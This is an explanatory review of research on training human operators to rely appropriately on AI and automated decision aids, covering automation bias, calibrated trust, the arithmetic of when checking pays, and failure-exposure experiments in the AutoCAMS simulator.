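# Training people to use AI decision aids: what the system can do and when to doubt it

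## What decision aids do and how people misuse them

A decision aid is an automated system that raises alerts or recommends a judgement or an action, but leaves the decision to a person. This person, called the operator, might be a pilot, a plant controller, a doctor or a member of an air-defence crew. No aid is right every time, so operators need some idea of when to follow it and when to doubt it. Training is the usual way to try to teach them this.

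*AutoGraph* (2025) describes a digital nuclear control room where a fault-diagnosis module classifies a fault from the plant's sensor readings. The operator then decides what type of fault it is and whether to start the matching procedure. In a pathology clinic, an image-reading aid estimates the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, and the pathologist gives the final figure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested an aid of this sort on 28 trained pathology experts. In the clinics of Penda Health, a primary care company in and around Nairobi, a large language model (a system that generates text after training on very large bodies of writing) reads the patient's record during the visit and suggests diagnoses, tests and treatments.

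*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes decision aids, where the user has to choose case by case whether to trust the system, from self-driving cars, where the user chooses whether to trust the system as a whole. Most of the difficulty in training operators comes from having to make this choice case by case.

### Alerts and recommendations

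An alert draws the operator's attention to something that may be wrong, and a recommendation proposes what to conclude or do about it. Many aids do both, including Penda's current tool, AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool's language model runs in the background and returns a colour (the alert), a reason for the colour, and an action to consider (the recommendation). Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore, and red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

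These functions fail in different ways. An alerting function can miss a real problem or go off when there is none, and adjusting the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. Clinicians who see too many alerts may begin to ignore them. In early testing at Penda, red alerts fired too often over missing parts of the patient's history. These alerts were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too drastic a change in how Penda's clinicians record a history, so the team chose a more lenient threshold. A recommendation can be wrong, usually without looking any different from a correct one.

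### Errors of omission and commission

Operators make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid raised no alert, and a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation. In *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured both in one experiment. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer, tracking a target with a joystick, pressing a button at each waypoint on a map and responding to gauges that strayed into the red. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced each event and recommended the response. Skitka warned these students that the aid was not completely reliable but that all their other instruments were.

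Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt at six and a wrong directive at another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, even though these contradicted gauges and a map that they knew to be accurate. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84. The aid improved average performance but also produced errors that rarely occurred without it, and roughly the same is true of most aids worth using.

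Such errors come from automation bias, the habit of using the aid's output instead of searching for and weighing the information. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it in airline pilots flying simulated scenarios. When explaining their decisions afterwards, some pilots "remembered" cues they had expected to see but that never appeared.

Complacency means checking an aid less than its real reliability warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a case from 2016, when Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot and reported that he had grown so comfortable that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls. Autopilot steers rather than just advising, but the lapse is the same. The case fits the finding of Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency arises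 when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. They treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping, and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

### Where the terms came from

This vocabulary comes from research on automation in the 1990s, much of it in the cockpit. By then, computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating and detecting malfunctions, and psychologists working with NASA wanted to know how this affected pilots. Skitka and Kathleen Mosier spent several years studying the errors that they called automation bias. When Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would have to account for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this was a comparison after the fact, and those pilots may simply have been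 more careful to begin with.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse (relying on it too much), disuse (neglecting it) and abuse (automating a function without due regard for the people left to work with it). They blamed disuse largely on false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the condition they want to detect is. AI researchers now mostly call misuse over-reliance and disuse under-reliance.

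### Too much reliance and too little

Over-reliance means accepting advice the operator should reject, and under-reliance means rejecting advice they should accept. An experiment by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, suggests that people don't divide into a credulous kind who over-rely and a stubborn kind who under-rely. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language-model aid's answers with the sources it cited and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

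Chanda and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the advice could make a difference. When a physician had been wrong and the aid was right, the physician switched to the aid's answer 64.3% of the time. Failing to switch, as happened in the other 35.7% of these cases, is under-reliance. When the physician had been right and the aid was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time and over-relied on the aid the other 35.4%. The same physicians, using the same aid, made both errors at almost the same rate.

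Over-reliance and under-reliance also occur in live care. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits in which Penda's clinicians had used the first version of AI Consult. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and in 67 of those the clinician had adopted the harmful advice wholly or in part. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of all visits, although 99% of the advice fitted local guidelines. This comparison somewhat overstates under-reliance, because the reviewers had no safety concern about most of the clinicians' original notes, and a good note may need no change.

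*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the successor tool in the same clinics. An expert panel examined 1,000 outputs that had come with a red alert and rated 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 of the 1,000 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the panel thought the clinician's choice unjustified in 716 cases. Treatment failure did not differ significantly between patients whose clinicians had the tool and patients whose clinicians did not. Agweyu and colleagues think uneven use of the tool may have hidden some of its effect.

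The alternative to both errors is calibrated reliance, which means relying on the aid more or less depending on how likely it is to be right in the case at hand. The review of visits includes two examples from the first AI Consult. In one, the model corrected an antihistamine dose to suit a two-year-old. In the other, it flagged a blood-oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although that reading is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A clinician with calibrated reliance would accept the corrected dose and dismiss the flag, without first deciding whether AI Consult is a good tool in general.

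### Trust is not reliance

Trust in a decision aid is different from reliance on it, though people often discuss misuse as a question of trust alone. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour. On their account, beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. A doctor may trust an aid but have no time to consult it, or doubt it but follow it anyway because the waiting room is full.

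The trust that Skitka's students expressed in the aid didn't match how much they relied on it. They guessed that its directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed about two thirds of its wrong directives. An instructor using a trust questionnaire would have recommended more confidence in the aid, even though the students already followed it too often when it was wrong.

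For this reason Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue for measuring whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Agreement with the aid is also an inadequate measure, because an operator who accepts everything from a highly accurate aid will score well without telling good advice from bad.

### Who knows what about the aid's failures

At least three parties hold some of the knowledge an operator needs: the developer, who builds the aid and writes its instructions; the deploying organisation, such as a hospital, an airline or a military unit, which puts the aid into use and trains the operators; and the operators themselves. Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to causes at much the same three levels: technical design, organisation and user. These roles can overlap. OpenAI built the model behind AI Consult, but Penda wrote the prompts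 and set the alert thresholds, so Penda was both a developer and the deploying organisation.

The developer knows how the aid performed in tests, but generally not how it will behave with one particular hospital's patients or one plant's ageing sensors. For example, the fault-diagnosis module in *AutoGraph* identified the initial fault with 100% accuracy, but that figure can only cover the kinds of fault in the test data.

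The deploying organisation can find that out by checking. Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen outputs of the first AI Consult and found none unsafe. The later review by Agweyu and colleagues found harmful recommendations at 7.8% of visits. At that rate the audit should have found seven or eight, so chance is a poor explanation for finding none. The two studies covered different months, and the reviewers may well have defined harm differently. Whatever the reason, training based on the audit would have made the tool seem safer to clinicians than training based on the review would.

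Operators know the case in front of them, which helps them spot some of the aid's errors. When a model read "FGC" in a clinical note as female genital circumcision, the clinician who had written it to mean "fair general condition" could see the mistake at once. But operators see the aid's advice one case at a time, and a clinician who sees a patient only once may never learn whether the advice was good. This makes it very hard for operators to work out how often an aid fails, let alone on what kinds of cases.

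### The problem for training

Training can change how much people rely on a decision aid without teaching them when to rely on it. Suppose a hospital introduces an aid by showing its doctors a series of difficult cases that the aid gets right. The doctors learn, correctly, that the aid is good, but not which cases it handles badly, so they will probably follow it more readily on those as well. If the hospital instead starts with warnings about invented facts and missed diagnoses, and the trainers can't specify where these errors occur, the doctors have little choice but to discount all the advice, including the large majority that is sound.

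In Lee and See's terms, trust has good resolution when it distinguishes finely between levels of capability, and functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions of the system rather than to the whole system. A demonstration or a general warning changes how much people trust the system, but not the resolution or specificity of that trust. Trust can also carry over from one system to another. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first encountered a more capable automated system extended that trust to other systems, which might be less capable.

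Physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues had a subtler form of the same problem. Each of them judged whether the aid's citations supported its answer. This was a useful cue, since the aid was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others. When a physician had been wrong and the aid was right, those who saw support switched to the right answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 34.0% for those who saw none. But when the physician had been right and the aid was wrong, those who saw support kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 for those who saw none. These numbers are small, and the citations weren't assigned at random, so the results don't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. They do suggest that a cue that is informative on average can still mislead people when the aid is wrong, which is when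 they most need to resist its advice.

The evidence on whether training can do better is very uneven. Theory can specify what an operator would need to know, but not whether anyone can learn it. In experiments with simulators, instructions or teaching examples, researchers know which advice is wrong and can count who follows it, but the participants often have no stake in the outcome. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Randomised trials with doctors use more relevant participants and can show whether a course changed their decisions, at least on the cases in the trial. Accidents show what happens when the stakes are real, but investigators select them because something went wrong, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Surveys record what operators believe and what training they received, but not how they act. An organisation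 can also introduce an aid in stages, starting with a silent trial, in which the aid runs on live cases but the people making the decisions cannot see its output. This shows how often the aid fails on the organisation's own cases, but the organisation can observe how operators respond to those failures only after it lets them see the output.

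## What an operator must know to rely on an aid correctly

When an aid's advice differs from the operator's own judgement, the operator must choose between them. Decision theory gives a rule for making this choice, and training should teach roughly what an operator needs to know to apply it.

### The decision rule

An operator should follow an aid's advice when the aid is more likely to be right than they are, given what they can see in that case. This includes the patient or the instruments, the advice itself, and the fact that it differs from their own view. The aid's average accuracy is only a starting point. An aid that is right 95% of the time may be right only half the time on blurred scans, and an operator looking at a blurred scan should use the lower figure.

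*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general version of the rule. In its model, a decision-maker receives one recommendation from a person and one from an AI system, looks at the case, and takes the one with the higher expected payoff. Comparing payoffs, and not just chances of being right, accounts for the fact that some errors are worse than others.

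Suppose an aid reads a scan as clear, the doctor suspects a tumour, and missing a tumour would be nine times as bad as ordering a needless follow-up. Accepting the all-clear and ordering the follow-up have equal expected harm when the chance of a tumour is 10% (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). The doctor should therefore accept the all-clear only if, after weighing both the scan and the advice, they think it is more than 90% likely to be right. But if the aid flags a tumour that the doctor cannot see, the doctor should order the follow-up as long as the flag is more than 10% likely to be right.

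Under this rule, whether a decision is good depends on what the operator could have known at the time. Much of the research judges decisions by their results instead. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance as agreeing with the aid when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Nobody can do that every time. An operator who follows advice that was 95% likely to be right has made a good decision, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. An instructor who marks that decision as a mistake may teach the operator to distrust sound advice.

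Judging an aid's advice case by case is worthwhile only if something in the case helps the operator judge it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that people should always follow an aid whose errors are random if it performs better than they do on average, and never follow it if it performs worse. That seems slightly too strong, because an operator may be certain of some answers and guessing at others, and should override the aid where they are certain. But Schemmer and colleagues are right that an operator has much more to learn about an aid whose errors follow a pattern.

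### Four outcomes when operator and aid disagree

To measure reliance, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer alone, see the advice, and then answer again. When the first answer differs from the advice and one of the two is right, there are four possible outcomes.

| First answer | Advice | What the operator does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Correct AI reliance |
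| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Incorrect AI reliance (over-reliance) |

Two rates describe how people use advice: how often they switch to right advice after being wrong, and how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice. Neither means much without the other. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw advice without explanations switched to right advice only 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they were mostly just sticking to their first answers. The researchers, however, took the 71.9% of cases in which people kept a right answer against wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice fairly well. The dermatology physicians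 studied by Chanda and colleagues switched to right advice nearly twice as often as to wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

These outcomes leave out every case where the operator's first answer matches the aid's. If both answers are influenza and the operator's final answer is too, nobody can tell whether the operator relied on the aid or held the same opinion independently. This gap is serious because in some of these cases both answers are wrong and nothing prompts a second look. Many omission errors happen this way, when the aid raises no alert and the operator hasn't noticed anything either. Researchers don't agree on how to score such cases. The review by Raees and Papangelis describes an older convention that counts accepting a shared wrong answer as over-reliance, whereas Schemmer and colleagues leave it unscored.

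The method is also difficult to use in practice because it needs a first answer. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that in many workplaces people never make an independent decision before seeing the advice. Asking them for one may also change the result, since people can anchor on their first guess.

### When checking pays

An obvious response to an imperfect aid is to tell operators to check everything, meaning that they examine each piece of advice and override it if it looks wrong. Whether this helps depends on three numbers:

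- e, the aid's error rate
- d, the share of the aid's errors that the operator catches and corrects
- f, the share of the aid's correct advice that the operator wrongly overrides

An operator who always follows the aid makes errors in a share e of cases. An operator who checks everything still lets through the errors they miss, which is e·(1 − d) of all cases, and creates new ones by overriding correct advice, which adds f·(1 − e). So checking reduces the number of errors only if

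d·e > f·(1 − e)

An aid that is right 95% of the time makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. Suppose an operator checks every recommendation, catching 60% of the aid's errors and wrongly overriding only 5% of its correct advice. Checking removes 30 errors but adds 47.5 (5% of 950), for a total of 67.5. The operator would have made fewer errors by always following the aid.

This happens because correct advice outnumbers wrong advice by 19 to 1. Raising d from 60% to 80% would only reduce total errors to 57.5, while halving f to 2.5% would reduce them to 43.75, fewer than always following the aid would give. With an accurate aid, training people to leave good advice alone may therefore be more useful than training them to spot bad advice. If the aid were right only 90% of the time, the same operator would make fewer errors by checking everything (85) than by always following it (100).

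Schoeffer and colleagues derive more general limits for decisions with two options. Final accuracy equals the aid's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which the person correctly overrides it, minus the share in which they wrongly override it. Anyone who overrides the aid more than twice as often as it errs will therefore do worse than the aid alone. For an aid that is right 95% of the time, that limit is 10% of cases. A person who cannot tell right advice from wrong, and so overrides both at the same rate, will never on average beat an aid that performs better than chance.

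Real people can do much worse than the decent checker in the example. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable, with advice that was right 75% of the time. The participants overrode the aid in 30.5% of trials, correctly in 9.7% and wrongly in 20.8%, so d was about 39% and f about 28%. Their accuracy was between 61.8% and 66.9%, depending on what the aid displayed. They could have scored 75% by always accepting its advice. The study paid participants a fixed amount and excluded professional dealers, so trained operators with something at stake may well do better.

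Measures that make people more sceptical of all advice have the same trade-off. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they accept advice, reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

### Checking only where the aid is weak

Suppose that 40 of the aid's 50 errors fall in 200 cases that the operator can recognise, such as scans from an old machine. The operator checks those 200 cases and follows the aid in the other 800, where 10 errors get through. In the 200, the operator catches 24 of the 40 errors, misses 16, and wrongly overrides 8 of the 160 correct recommendations. The total is 10 + 16 + 8 = 34 errors.

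| What the operator does | Aid's errors let through | Correct advice overridden | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Checks all 1,000 cases | 20 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| Checks only the 200 weak cases | 26 | 8 | 34 |

With the same skill at checking, the operator got better results by doubting the aid only on the old machine's scans than by accepting all its answers, and worse results by doubting it on every scan. The aid is wrong on 20% of the old machine's scans, so checking them corrects an error in 12% of cases (d·e) and introduces one in only 4% (f·(1 − e)). On the other 800 scans the aid's error rate is 1.25%, and checking them would remove 6 errors and add 39.5.

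The example assumes that every error is equally serious, a caught error always becomes a right answer, checking takes no time, the operator recognises all 200 weak cases, and d and f are the same everywhere.

The best policy depends heavily on how bad each kind of error is assumed to be. If letting one of the aid's errors through is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a mistaken override, checking everything is better than always following the aid. If it is more than about 6.6 times as bad, checking everything is also better than checking only the 200. Imperfect recognition is less of a problem. An operator who recognises only half of the weak cases, containing half of the errors in that group, still reduces the total to 42.

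The least safe assumption is probably that d stays the same, since a scan that is hard for the aid may be hard for the doctor too. Even if d drops, with f at 5%, checking the weak cases is worthwhile as long as the operator catches more than 20% of the errors there.

The example also shows why trainers shouldn't set a target for how often operators accept the advice. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, observe that researchers have no agreed acceptance rate to aim for. They list several tests for excessive reliance, including whether people accept the advice more often than the aid is right. The operator who checks only the weak cases accepts 96.8% of the advice from an aid that is right 95% of the time, so this test would classify that operator as over-reliant. The operator who checks everything accepts about 92% and would pass, despite making twice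 as many errors.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds the automation's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Trust has poor resolution when large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. Trust can also have functional specificity, which means it differs between parts of the system, and temporal specificity, which means it follows changes in capability from one moment to the next.

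An operator who believes that each piece of the aid's advice is 95% likely to be right is calibrated on average but has no resolution, meaning they can't tell which advice is more likely to be wrong. If all errors are equally serious and the operator has no better judgement of their own, they can only follow the aid every time and make 50 errors. The operator who makes 34 errors knows that the aid is right on 80% of the old machine's scans and 98.75% of the others. A course that taught only the aid's overall accuracy could therefore achieve its aim and still leave operators with no reason ever to disagree with the aid.

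Guo and colleagues separate the same two problems in experimental data by calculating how much people lose from relying on an aid too much or too little overall, and how much they lose from following it in the wrong cases. In one experiment they reanalysed, people answered law-school admission questions with an aid about as accurate as they were. The participants followed the aid more often than was ideal, but they lost very little by this. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. This won't hold everywhere. In another experiment they reanalysed, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so consistently better than the people that even someone who chose perfectly between the AI's answer and their own would have gained little over always following the AI.

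People seem able to develop specific trust. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered people's trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. People also kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand, and a small unpredictable fault reduced trust more than a large constant one. In one study of air traffic control decision aids whose reliability depended on the situation, training made trust more appropriate.

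But people can also trust an aid for the wrong reason. The aid in the used-car experiment assessed each car separately from its photographs and its specifications, and Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that its overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Showing participants the separate assessments raised their acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered their rate of overriding wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The change came in cases where the assessments agreed, which participants wrongly took as a sign that the advice was right. An operator who has to guess when to trust an aid may well make a similar mistake.

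### Why experience teaches too little

Operators mostly can't learn about an aid's rare failures just by using it. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, gives the example of a failure that happens 0.1% of the time across all users and that a typical user never meets. At that rate, an operator who handles 1,000 cases has about a 37% chance of seeing no failure at all. After 300 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

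The errors in the worked example are much more common, but the operator has to learn where they cluster, which is harder than learning how many there are. Of the first 50 cases, about ten will come from the old machine. The aid will probably be wrong on two of those ten, but it has about an 11% chance of getting all ten right.

Even this assumes that somebody tells the operator each time the aid was wrong. Without such feedback, the operator who checks everything will override the aid in 77.5 of 1,000 cases and may conclude that it is wrong nearly 8% of the time, although most of those overrides were the operator's own mistakes. An operator who never checks will see no errors. In both cases, experience will confirm what the operator already believed. Lee and See describe similar loops, in which people who trust a system monitor it less and so trust it more, while people who distrust one stop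 using it and so never see it work.

Some decline in checking is reasonable. Lee and See cite the argument that operators who look less often at a reliable system may be balancing the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. The inequality above gives the same result, since operators gain less from checking when e is smaller. But operators can't estimate e precisely from their own cases and will be slow to notice if it changes, so either someone with more data has to tell them or they have to encounter the failures in training. Wickens recommends both explaining how and when the aid can fail and letting operators meet their first failure during training, because people retain lessons from experience better than from description.

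### What training should teach

Lee and See recommended that operators learn an automated system's expected reliability, the mechanisms behind its behaviour, its intended use, and how different situations affect what it can do. The decision rule and the checking inequality add points about the operator, making six training goals in all.

1. Operators should know the aid's strengths, including roughly how often it is right on the kinds of case it handles well. Otherwise they will tend to override good advice, which did the most damage in the worked example.

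2. They should know the conditions in which it fails. The description has to use features that they can recognise before they know the right answer, such as the type of scanner, the age of the patient or a missing reading. "The system may make mistakes" is no help with this.

3. They should know its kinds of error: whether it tends to miss problems or raise false alarms, and whether it leans towards certain answers. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, describe how a screening tool trained on data from a dengue outbreak might later diagnose too much dengue. In their experiment with 46 people, an aid with this sort of skew made it harder for users to rely on it appropriately. An operator who knows about the skew can ask for more evidence before accepting a diagnosis of dengue than before accepting one of a common cold.

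4. They should know their own accuracy, because the rule compares the aid's chance of being right with theirs. People are not always good at judging this. Lee and See cite a study in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did. Ma and Lei (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimated people's chances of being right from how they would perform on similar cases. In an experiment with 293 participants, using these estimates together with the aid's chance of being right led to more appropriate trust than using the aid's confidence alone.

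5. They should know how to check, preferably against evidence that doesn't come from the aid, as Skitka's students could have done by looking at their gauges. Reading the aid's explanation is a poor substitute, since according to *In Search of Verifiability* explanations have rarely produced appropriate reliance. Practice should include plenty of correct advice, and instructors should count the good recommendations that a trainee rejects as well as the bad ones that they catch.

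6. They should know when to hand over or stop. The decision rule only picks the better of two answers, and both may be poor. If neither the operator nor the aid is likely to be right, the case should go to a colleague or wait for another test, if there is time. And if the aid is working outside its intended use, or a software update or failing sensor has changed how it behaves, the error rates that the operator learned in training may no longer apply, and the operator should stop using it until someone has measured them again.

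## Simulator experiments: letting the aid fail during training

Failure exposure follows Wickens's advice to let operators meet their first failure in training. The aid misses a problem or gives wrong advice, and the trainee has to cope with it. Much of the evidence on whether this works comes from one simulation and one group of psychologists, around Dietrich Manzey at the Berlin Institute of Technology.

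### The AutoCAMS simulation

AutoCAMS runs on an ordinary computer and simulates the life-support system of a spacecraft. Five subsystems keep oxygen, pressure, temperature and other cabin conditions within their target ranges until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. An aid called AFIRA then raises an alarm and gives a diagnosis, and in most versions it also recommends what to do. The operator accepts the diagnosis or works out a different one, then sends a repair order. A correct order fixes the fault after 60 seconds, so if the fault remains, the operator knows the order was wrong. Meanwhile, the operator must also record a reading every minute and click on an icon that appears at random. These smaller jobs compete with the aid for the operator's attention.

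AutoCAMS is useful for studying reliance because operators have to click on a reading to see it, which leaves a record of every check. Tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the last few minutes are all hidden this way, and each disappears again after ten seconds. For each fault, the researchers identified the readings needed to confirm or refute the diagnosis, then calculated what share of them the operator opened before sending the repair order. A score of 1 means the operator opened all of them, and 0 means the operator accepted the diagnosis without opening any.

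This score covers only the aid's diagnoses. When the aid shows no alarm, there is no diagnosis to check, so the researchers counted how many readings per minute the operator opened in the two minutes before a fault began. An operator who opens very few readings is trusting the aid to notice problems.

### Failures of one function

The group first tested training in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses. In an experiment with 24 people, some saw wrong diagnoses during training and the others were only told that the aid might fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but some complacency remained, and about a fifth of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. The training also seemed to improve only the checking of diagnoses, because people who had seen wrong ones didn't look at the instruments any more often when the aid showed no alarm.

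In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested the opposite kind of failure, in which the aid misses a fault. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one from the analysis for ignoring the instructions. The students first practised finding and managing faults without the aid. On a second day they practised with it on ten faults, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid handled all ten faults correctly. For the other half, it missed two and diagnosed the other eight correctly. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit so they would learn of any they had overlooked.

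The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. While the aid showed no alarm, students who had experienced misses in training opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with about 14 for those who had only heard the warning. At the first missed fault, 80% of the warned-only group failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18.2% of the group that had experienced misses.

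At the second missed fault the gap had nearly closed, with 22.2% of the warned-only group and again 18.2% of the other group overlooking it. The warned-only students had by then experienced one miss, and they had apparently learned about as much from it as the others had from two misses in training. Failure exposure may therefore not make operators any better than experience eventually would, but it lets them meet their first failure in a classroom instead of a cockpit or a control room, which is a large advantage when the failure is rare and dangerous.

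Experiencing misses in training did not change how students treated diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting one. About 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups, even though the aid had recently failed to notice two faults. The checking scores are better evidence that experience of misses doesn't carry over to diagnoses, because they come from the first nine faults. The warned-only group met two misses later in the test, before the wrong diagnosis, so by then both groups had experienced misses.

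The students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had checked earlier diagnoses more thoroughly. On the first nine faults, they opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed the wrong diagnosis. How closely students watched the instruments when there was no alarm made no difference to whether they followed it.

Bahner and colleagues regard this as good news in one respect, because the students distrusted only the function that had failed and not the whole aid, which is the functional specificity that Lee and See describe. But a training session in which the aid fails at one task also shows it succeeding at the others. The students who experienced misses had also seen eight correct diagnoses out of eight, and despite the warning they behaved as though the diagnoses needed no more checking than before. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures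 of every function the aid has. For a tool like Penda's AI Consult, that would mean at least a green light on an unsafe treatment plan, a red alert when there is no problem, and a plausible but harmful suggestion.

In a later experiment, forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control task. Some practised with an aid that worked perfectly, some with one that missed faults, and some with one that detected faults but misdiagnosed them. A week later, all of them were tested for three hours with an aid that failed in both ways. Those who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, much as in Berlin. The groups started the test with different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the session, probably because everyone was experiencing the same failures.

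In that experiment, wrong diagnoses caused many more errors than misses did. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) found a similar difference among people who had never seen their aid fail. After several trials with perfect advice, one group suddenly got no advice and another got wrong advice. Both did worse than when the aid had worked, but wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy much more. People who get no advice at least know they have to work out the answer themselves. If a course has time for only one kind of failure, wrong recommendations are probably the better choice, although operators who train only on those may not watch any more closely for problems the aid misses.

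### One failure and many successes

An aid that works well succeeds far more often than it fails, so the effect of a failure in training might soon wear off. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reported an experiment on this, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) described it more fully. Eighty-eight engineering students learned to manage AutoCAMS faults by hand and then practised briefly with an aid that was always right. The researchers told them the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should always check its diagnoses.

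The aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong for half of the students and correct for the other half. Everyone then had a run of five or twenty correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before (20.5%) followed the final diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%).

The early failure also had a lasting effect on checking. In the longer run, students who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. This difference didn't shrink over the two hours, even though trust in the aid slowly recovered after dropping sharply at the early failure. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one wrong one.

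A longer run of successes did not make people more likely to follow the final wrong diagnosis, though Reichenbach and colleagues had also expected that it would. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, six of 22 followed it after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after twenty. The difference is small enough to be chance, and twenty successes is a very short run compared with what an operator sees in a year. But the result gives some reason to think that having seen a failure matters more than how long ago it was, at least within an afternoon.

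### Looking without seeing

In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, a fifth of the students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it, so complacency cannot explain their errors.

Manzey and colleagues tested this in another experiment, with 56 students. Fourteen worked without an aid throughout. The other 42 used one of three versions of the aid: one that only gave a diagnosis, one that also listed the steps to take, and one that carried out those steps once the student agreed. The aid was always right in training, although the researchers again warned the students to check. In the main session, it diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between the versions. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

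The students with the aid had mostly done as instructed. On average they opened 93.5% of the strictly necessary readings, and as the session went on they skipped more readings, mainly ones that were useful but not essential. They checked slightly less when checking took more work, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible faults apart. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened everything they needed to see that it was wrong.

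Students who caught the error spent noticeably more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something didn't fit, while students who missed it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues call this failure "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something directly in front of them.

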